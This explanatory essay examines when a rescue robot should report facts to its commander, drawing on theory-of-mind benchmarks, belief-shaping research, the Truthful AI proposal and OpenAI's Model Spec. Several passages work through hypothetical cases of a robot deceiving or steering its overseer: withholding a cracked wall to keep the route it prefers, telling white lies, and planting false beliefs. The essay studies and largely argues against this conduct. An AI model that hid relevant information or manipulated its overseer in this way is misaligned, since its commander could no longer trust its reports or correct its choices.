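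The calculation by Buehler and Weisswange handles this better because it accounts for what the person might do next. In practice, the robot could wait only until the last moment when a correction is still easy. For the blocked route, that is after the commander gives the order and before the team sets out. By then, the order itself gives the robot evidence of whether the commander knows about the blockage. If the team leaves immediately, or if the robot might lose radio contact, it should speak sooner.

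### Language models as judges of belief

Both MindClaw and the wheelchair robot use language models to help work out what people believe, but early results gave reasons for caution. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict how a person would see a robot's behaviour. They wrote 20 situations, some involving a commander in a search-and-rescue mission. In one, a robot picks up a medical kit in a hallway and steps to the left, and GPT-4 has to determine whether someone watching could predict the rest of the robot's plan.

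GPT-4 did well on the plain versions, with answers close to those of 100 people who took the same test. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the human observer could not see the robot. The right answer was now "can't say", since nobody can judge behaviour they haven't seen. GPT-4 got one of the 20 right. It apparently answered from what the text said about the robot rather than from what the observer could have known. A robot that made this mistake would assume that its commander had seen everything the robot had done.

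The comparison with people is less complete because they did not see all 20 altered situations. Twenty people watched a video of one situation with the robot blurred out, and 75% of them correctly answered "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images reported that it couldn't see the robot, but still answered the question wrongly.

The models in that study date from 2023, so we can infer little about current systems from their failures. Later successes also need careful interpretation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that standard false-belief stories and their answers are all over the internet and probably in most models' training data. One good result on such a story is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason about beliefs, and researchers have designed new tests to avoid this problem.

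MindHelper is a much harder test than answering a written question. A model has to follow events as they happen, decide whether somebody needs help, and act at the right moment:

| | Helped in time when help was needed | Stayed silent when it wasn't | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 99.5% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12% | 94% | 53% |
| MindClaw | 36% | 99.9% | 68% |

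The averages are misleading, because a robot that never does anything would score 50%. One of the other models that Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested stayed silent in every episode. Anyone evaluating a commander's robot should examine the two kinds of error separately, because most moments don't call for a report and silence will usually look right.

These scores don't show that the models misjudge beliefs, because a model might understand that David is wrong about the apple and still act too late or in the wrong way. The tests also used simulated homes and models from the first half of 2026, and the robot helped mainly by doing things for people. Reporting a fact is easier than fetching an apple, so a commander's robot might do better.

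How MindClaw stores information seems to matter more than which language model it uses. Its dispatcher decides whether to update a belief, reason about one or do nothing. In cases that required action, it chose correctly 64% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 61% with Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. That suggests a robot should keep an explicit table of what its commander has seen and been told, instead of relying on a language model to reconstruct it from a long record of events.

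### Asking the commander, and guessing wrong

A robot can also ask the commander. Zahedi and colleagues describe systems that improve their model of a person by asking questions, or by learning from the person's own questions and criticisms. Asking about a single fact is rarely worthwhile, because a question like "Do you know that the west stairwell is blocked?" takes as long to read as the report, gives the commander the same information, and also requires an answer.

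Questions are more useful when one answer helps the robot decide whether to report many facts. If the robot knows of a dozen changes since an old floor plan, it can ask which edition the commander is using. An answer of "the new one" could make a dozen reports unnecessary. Asking which route the commander intends to use can also show which changes matter. The best time for such questions is probably before the mission, when they don't interrupt anything.

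When the robot can't ask and has little evidence, which error does less harm depends on the stakes and on how many facts are involved. Wrongly assuming that the commander knows about the blocked route loses 36 points, compared with 5 for wrongly assuming that they don't. For one important fact, the robot should lean towards assuming the commander doesn't know it.

That policy works less well as the number of facts grows. Suppose the commander is 90% likely to know each of ten facts with the same stakes. Reporting all ten costs 50 points in reading time and gains an average of 36, so on this evidence the robot should report none of them. If the commander is only 50% likely to know each fact, the average gain rises to 180. The cost per report is also likely to rise, because people who keep hearing what they already know may stop listening, as participants in the GOMA study did with irrelevant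 news.

The robot may also be wrong about the building. When the commander's belief seems false to the robot, the commander may have newer information. The robot can therefore state the source of the disagreement: "West stairwell was blocked at 10:02. Your floor plan shows it open." A commander who knows that a crew cleared the stairs at 10:15 can then correct the robot.

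## Is it honest for a robot to stay silent?

A robot that can tell which facts its commander is missing can also decide to leave them missing. Whether that is honest depends mostly on why it keeps quiet. Four cases could come up in the same search:

- Leaving out what does not matter: the robot borrows equipment, returns it in time and never mentions it.
- Delaying what does matter: the robot finds the west stairwell blocked while the commander is treating a casualty, and waits until the commander has finished.
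- Leaving something out to steer the commander: the robot finds a cracked wall on route A, judges that the wall will hold, and keeps quiet because the commander might switch to the slower route B.
- Stating a falsehood because it is shorter: the robot reports that the fire door to the west wing is blocked, when the door is fine and the real obstacles are two separate ones behind it.

The loan is the easy case because nothing depended on it. Delaying a report is honest as long as the news arrives before the decision, but it becomes an omission if the team leaves early. Suppose the report is worth 36 points, interrupting now subtracts 15 and interrupting later subtracts 5. Reporting now scores 21 points, while waiting scores 31 if the news arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of being too late is below about a third. A commander might well want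 a stricter limit.

The cracked wall is a harder case. Suppose the robot values route A at 92 points and route B at 80, and predicts an even chance that news of the crack would make the commander switch from A to B. Reporting the crack then gives an average of 86, which is 6 points worse than silence even before counting the commander's reading time. So the robot stays silent because the news might change the commander's mind, whereas it kept quiet about the loan because that news would change nothing.

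The false report about the fire door gives the commander a new mistaken belief, whereas an omission leaves an existing one uncorrected. If a survivor later calls from a ground-floor room in the west wing, the commander will think the team can't get in by the door.

Silence can also amount to a false statement if the robot and the commander have agreed what it means. A commander who has told the robot to report any change to a planned route will take silence to mean that the routes are clear. If the robot then doesn't report the blocked stairwell, it misleads the commander almost as surely as if it had said the stairs were open.

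### How a model built to help can be used to steer

To avoid interrupting the commander needlessly, a robot predicts how the commander will act if it sends a message or stays silent. With no extra software, it can use the same predictions to find the message or silence that would lead the commander to the choice its own calculation favours.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, argue that a robot can have reason to mislead its teammates without malice and without misunderstanding what people want. A robot may have exactly the goal its team gave it but also have more information or computing power than its teammates, and so find that the team does best when one of them believes something false. They call it belief shaping when a robot plans to get the behaviour it needs by changing a person's beliefs rather than anything physical.

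In their work on model reconciliation, only one constraint rules out false explanations, which is that every correction the robot gives must agree with what the robot itself believes. Without it, the search for the shortest explanation can also return falsehoods, some of which will be shorter than any true explanation. Chakraborti writes that all the cases in the paper come from slightly changed versions of algorithms he had developed with good intentions.

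A defender of belief models can reply that people constantly predict how their colleagues will react, and that a robot without such a model would also mislead people, by leaving out information it didn't know they needed. This is a fair reason to keep the model, but it doesn't settle how the robot should use it.

A robot that scores messages by how much it expects them to improve the decision will stay silent about the crack. A partial remedy is to score them only by whether they would change the decision. The robot would then report the crack, because an even chance of a switch is a large change. GOMA's measure works this way. It doesn't account for the stakes, but it also doesn't depend on which choice the robot favours. A robot could use expected improvement to rank its reports and expected change to decide which ones it must not withhold.

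The robot can then make its case openly: "The wall on route A is cracked. I checked it, and it should hold." The commander will probably stay with route A, and loses only the time it takes to read two sentences. But a commander who knows that walls of that type fail without warning can overrule the robot.

### What people thought of misleading a teammate

Chakraborti and Kambhampati also asked 147 people what they thought of such behaviour, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paying them a dollar each. Participants saw the floor plan of a building after an earthquake and imagined that two teammates were searching it for victims. Of the participants, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 48 imagined misleading a robot, and 50 judged a robot that misled its human teammate.

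Everyone considered the same three situations and rated on a five-point scale whether the behaviour was fine:

| Situation | What the searcher does | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | Says untruthfully that an area has been searched and is clear, so that the teammate goes elsewhere | Two camps, with no significant difference between the groups |
| White lie | Explains a roundabout route by saying that one door is blocked, instead of listing several piles of rubble | More favourable, with about 60% approving when the teammate was a robot |
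| Manipulated route | Blocks the teammate's path, so that the teammate has to unlock a door the searcher has no key for | Ambivalent when both were human; about 60% approved when a robot was on the receiving end |

Across all the questions, answers in every group clustered at "agree" and "disagree", with relatively few in the middle. Answers were almost the same whether a human or a robot misled a human. The manipulated route was a partial exception, since people accepted it more readily from a robot than from a human. Approval was about ten percentage points higher when the robot was misled.

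The researchers then asked whether it would still be fine if a replay at the end of the mission were likely to reveal what had happened. This made little difference to people's views of belief shaping. Approval of the white lie disappeared, except where the teammate was a robot, and support for manipulating the route fell in all three groups.

These results apply only indirectly to a robot that stays silent, because the experiment tested false statements and manipulation but not omission alone. The manipulated route comes closest, since the teammate never learns why the path is blocked, but the searcher also physically obstructs the teammate and makes their route longer. People might well be more tolerant of a robot that only fails to mention something.

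The wording may also have raised approval. Each question included the benefit as a reason for the deception, such as that the falsehood "achieves greater teaming performance", so participants never had to consider a lie that went wrong. For the manipulated route, participants judged whether it was fine to provide "this untrue information", although the searcher in that situation says nothing. Participants also answered as the one doing the misleading or as a judge of the robot, not as the person misled, which would be the commander's position.

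If people disagree this sharply about helpful lies, a designer can't assume a particular commander would approve of one.

Another result suggests that the white lie was unnecessary. Participants also rated a true explanation that was more general than the robot's actual reasoning, namely that the two halves of the building did not connect in the upper part of the map. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected, and more than half approved. Support was about ten points higher when a robot gave the explanation and twenty points higher when a robot received it. The robot with two obstacles behind the fire door could likewise say, "No way up from the west wing," which is true and as short as the lie.

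### Whether a helpful lie is ever justified

Sometimes a robot can't say what it needs to in a short, true sentence. The argument for allowing a falsehood then is utilitarian. If a few untrue words get a team to a survivor sooner, the survivor is better off, and the commander might agree afterwards. Chakraborti and Kambhampati take this argument seriously without endorsing it, and compare it with the long tradition of doctors keeping things from patients. A text attributed to Hippocrates advises doctors to conceal most things during treatment. In the nineteenth century, the American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a patient has no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag.

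Support for withholding information from patients has fallen a great deal, among both doctors and patients. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite a British case, *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a surgeon had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The court held the surgeon responsible without requiring the patient to prove that the warning would have led her to refuse the operation. It evidently thought a person could be owed information even if it would not change what they did. A robot using EVRI would have valued the warning at zero if it predicted that she would go ahead anyway.

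The comparison has limits. Doctors and patients have well-understood roles, and treatment aims to restore patients' independence. A commander is in charge of the robot and answers for the result, so concealment is harder to defend here than it was for Holmes.

Lies can also do what the philosopher Sissela Bok calls cumulative harm. Placebos work only while patients trust their doctors, and learning that doctors prescribe placebos reduces that trust. A robot's warnings similarly depend on trust. In the earlier route example, a warning is worth 27 points if the commander acts on such warnings 75% of the time. If the commander catches the robot in a lie and then acts on only half its warnings, each is worth 18. Suppose a white lie saves 5 points of reading time, the commander has a one in ten chance of finding out, and the robot has 20 such warnings still to send. The expected loss is 0.1 ×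 20 × 9 = 18 points, more than three times what the lie saved.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose in *Truthful AI* that AI systems be judged by what they state, whatever the effects, so the permission would not depend on such calculations. They argue that the harm done by a falsehood is difficult and expensive to trace, and that people can be harmed without ever realising they were deceived. In a rescue, it would be very hard to establish afterwards whether the lie about the fire door had helped.

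Some argue that AI systems could meet a stricter standard of honesty than people do. Machines may be able to tell the truth more consistently, others can monitor them more easily, and few people would defend a machine's right to lie. The usual deterrents against lying also work less well on machines, because courts and colleagues often look for an intention to deceive, and nobody can hold a machine personally liable.

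"Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Suppose a robot passed the west stairs 40 minutes ago, there have been two aftershocks since, and it now reports, "West stairs clear." The report is negligent even if the robot has no evidence that the stairs are blocked. The robot could avoid the negligence by including the time it saw them, as in "West stairs clear at 10:02."

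Evans and colleagues prefer this to a standard of honesty, which requires only that a system's statements match its beliefs. If a system gains by saying something false, an honesty check gives it an incentive to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. A robot trained to interrupt less could go wrong in a similar way. If its designers penalise every interruption and check only that it reports whatever it rates as important, training will favour a robot that rates very little as important. The designers would have to check whether the facts it omitted turned out to matter.

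The standard forbids a robot from telling white lies or reporting that it searched an area when it didn't. But it applies only to statements, so a robot that says nothing about the cracked wall doesn't violate the standard.

### What AI developers ask of their models

Some robots now use general-purpose language models to choose their messages, so the rules that developers write for those models are relevant here. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants the models behind ChatGPT and its developer interface to behave. The October 2025 version, since replaced, included a rule against lying by omission, which it defined as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth".

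That is broader than a test based on decisions. A report that lowers the estimated chance of a clear route from 90% to 80% doesn't change the commander's choice, but it arguably changes their understanding. OpenAI also allowed for overload. When a model's actions had extensive side effects, it was to give the key points first and offer a detailed record on request.

Under the 2025 rule, an explicit instruction could permit the model to withhold something, but the model could not infer permission from context. A robot could therefore have left items in the log if its commander had listed them in writing, but not just because the commander looked busy. The rule also prohibited white lies told to make someone feel better. When a model had to protect confidential information, OpenAI preferred that it refuse to answer rather than lie by omission, and lie by omission rather than make a false statement.

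The company that builds the product could also give the explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a chatbot to deflect questions about which model it runs on, and the chatbot complies. A rescue agency that set up a robot could presumably have told it to withhold information from the commander in the field.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document is now organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

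The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also has a principle on human oversight that no user or developer can override. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a model must not hide or falsify relevant information, directly or indirectly, and should cooperate with authorised people who monitor, correct or stop it. A commander with the power to stop the robot seems to be one of these people. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that models are supposed to make errors and risks visible.

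At the same time, OpenAI loosened its rule on controlling and communicating side effects so that users can now override it. Mowshowitz (2026) regrets this in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, but also cites an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it changes little in practice. Together, the two changes suggest that a commander could tell a robot not to mention borrowed equipment, but that nobody could tell it to conceal relevant information from the people overseeing it.

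In another passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may raise things the person has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A robot that hides the crack in the wall because it expects the commander to thank it later is treating its prediction as the commander's decision.

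Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. But one example that KIberblick describes also applies to robots. A software agent pays routine bills without telling the user, but asks first if the bank details have changed, which may be a sign of fraud.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as centred on character and virtue. Rules are useful to a commander because someone can check a robot's record against them. Good character, if training can produce it, might cope better with a situation that no rule foresaw. Neither approach guarantees how a given robot will behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

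### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Four safeguards come up repeatedly: the commander agrees beforehand to what the robot leaves out, and the robot keeps a complete log, answers truthfully when asked, and always reports its own errors.

Advance consent works well for the loan, because a commander who has said, "Don't tell me about equipment that comes back within 15 minutes," has no reason to feel deceived. But the commander can agree only to kinds of omission, since nobody can approve leaving out a particular fact without hearing it. The agreement also binds only the person who made it, and the second searcher, whose team owned the equipment, might want different terms.

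Consent may also go out of date. In an example from OpenAI's new Model Spec, reported by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now wants to order a cake. OpenAI says the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than place the order without comment or refuse flatly. A robot could ask the same question when a commander who filtered out battery reports starts asking about batteries.

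Consent to steering is much more doubtful. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask what a user agreement to being deceived for the greater good would look like, and who would be liable when it went wrong. A commander who tells the robot to hold back any news that might lead to a worse decision has handed the decision to the robot. That may be sensible for a choice of stairs, but the honest way to do it is to let the robot choose the stairs.

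A complete log makes concealment easier to discover, which matters because the replay in the thought experiment lowered approval of some deceptions. The log has to record each fact before the robot decides whether to report it, or facts left out of the reports will be missing from the log as well. But if each of ten robots notes a change every 30 seconds, the log grows by 1,200 entries an hour, which is more than any commander will read.

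It would help if the robot also recorded why it stayed silent, including what it predicted the commander would do with and without the report. These predictions are the same for the borrowed equipment but differ for the cracked wall, so a reviewer could find possible cases of steering by searching for records where they differ. The search would miss cases where the robot wrongly predicted that a fact wouldn't matter, and it would usually come too late to affect the decision.

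Requiring truthful answers adds no reports until somebody asks a question, and it rules out the lie about the fire door. But the commander has to ask, and people guiding robots often don't. A true answer to a narrow question can also mislead. If the commander asks, "Is route A open?" and the robot says only "Yes," the commander doesn't learn about the crack. The rule needs to require an answer that includes whatever the commander would want to know in asking, such as "Yes, but there is a cracked wall halfway along."

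A robot's own errors deserve separate treatment because the robot is a poor judge of them. If it has misread the building, it will judge the mistake using the same misreading and conclude that it doesn't matter. People have an obvious motive to hide mistakes, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that this is one of the two main sources of deception between doctors and patients, the other being bad news. A robot can leave an error unreported without any such motive, simply because its software rates the error as unimportant.

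Taken literally, though, a ban on filtering errors would give the commander far too many corrections to read. Uber's car in Tempe changed its classification of the pedestrian several times in a few seconds, and a robot in a dusty building might correct itself hundreds of times an hour. The rule can work if it covers only errors the commander may be relying on: a report that has turned out to be false, an order the robot did not carry out as given, or a sensor that has stopped working. If the robot said at 10:02 that the stairs were clear and finds at 10:10 that it was looking at the wrong stairs, it should say so however busy the commander is. Corrections to things it never reported can go in the log.
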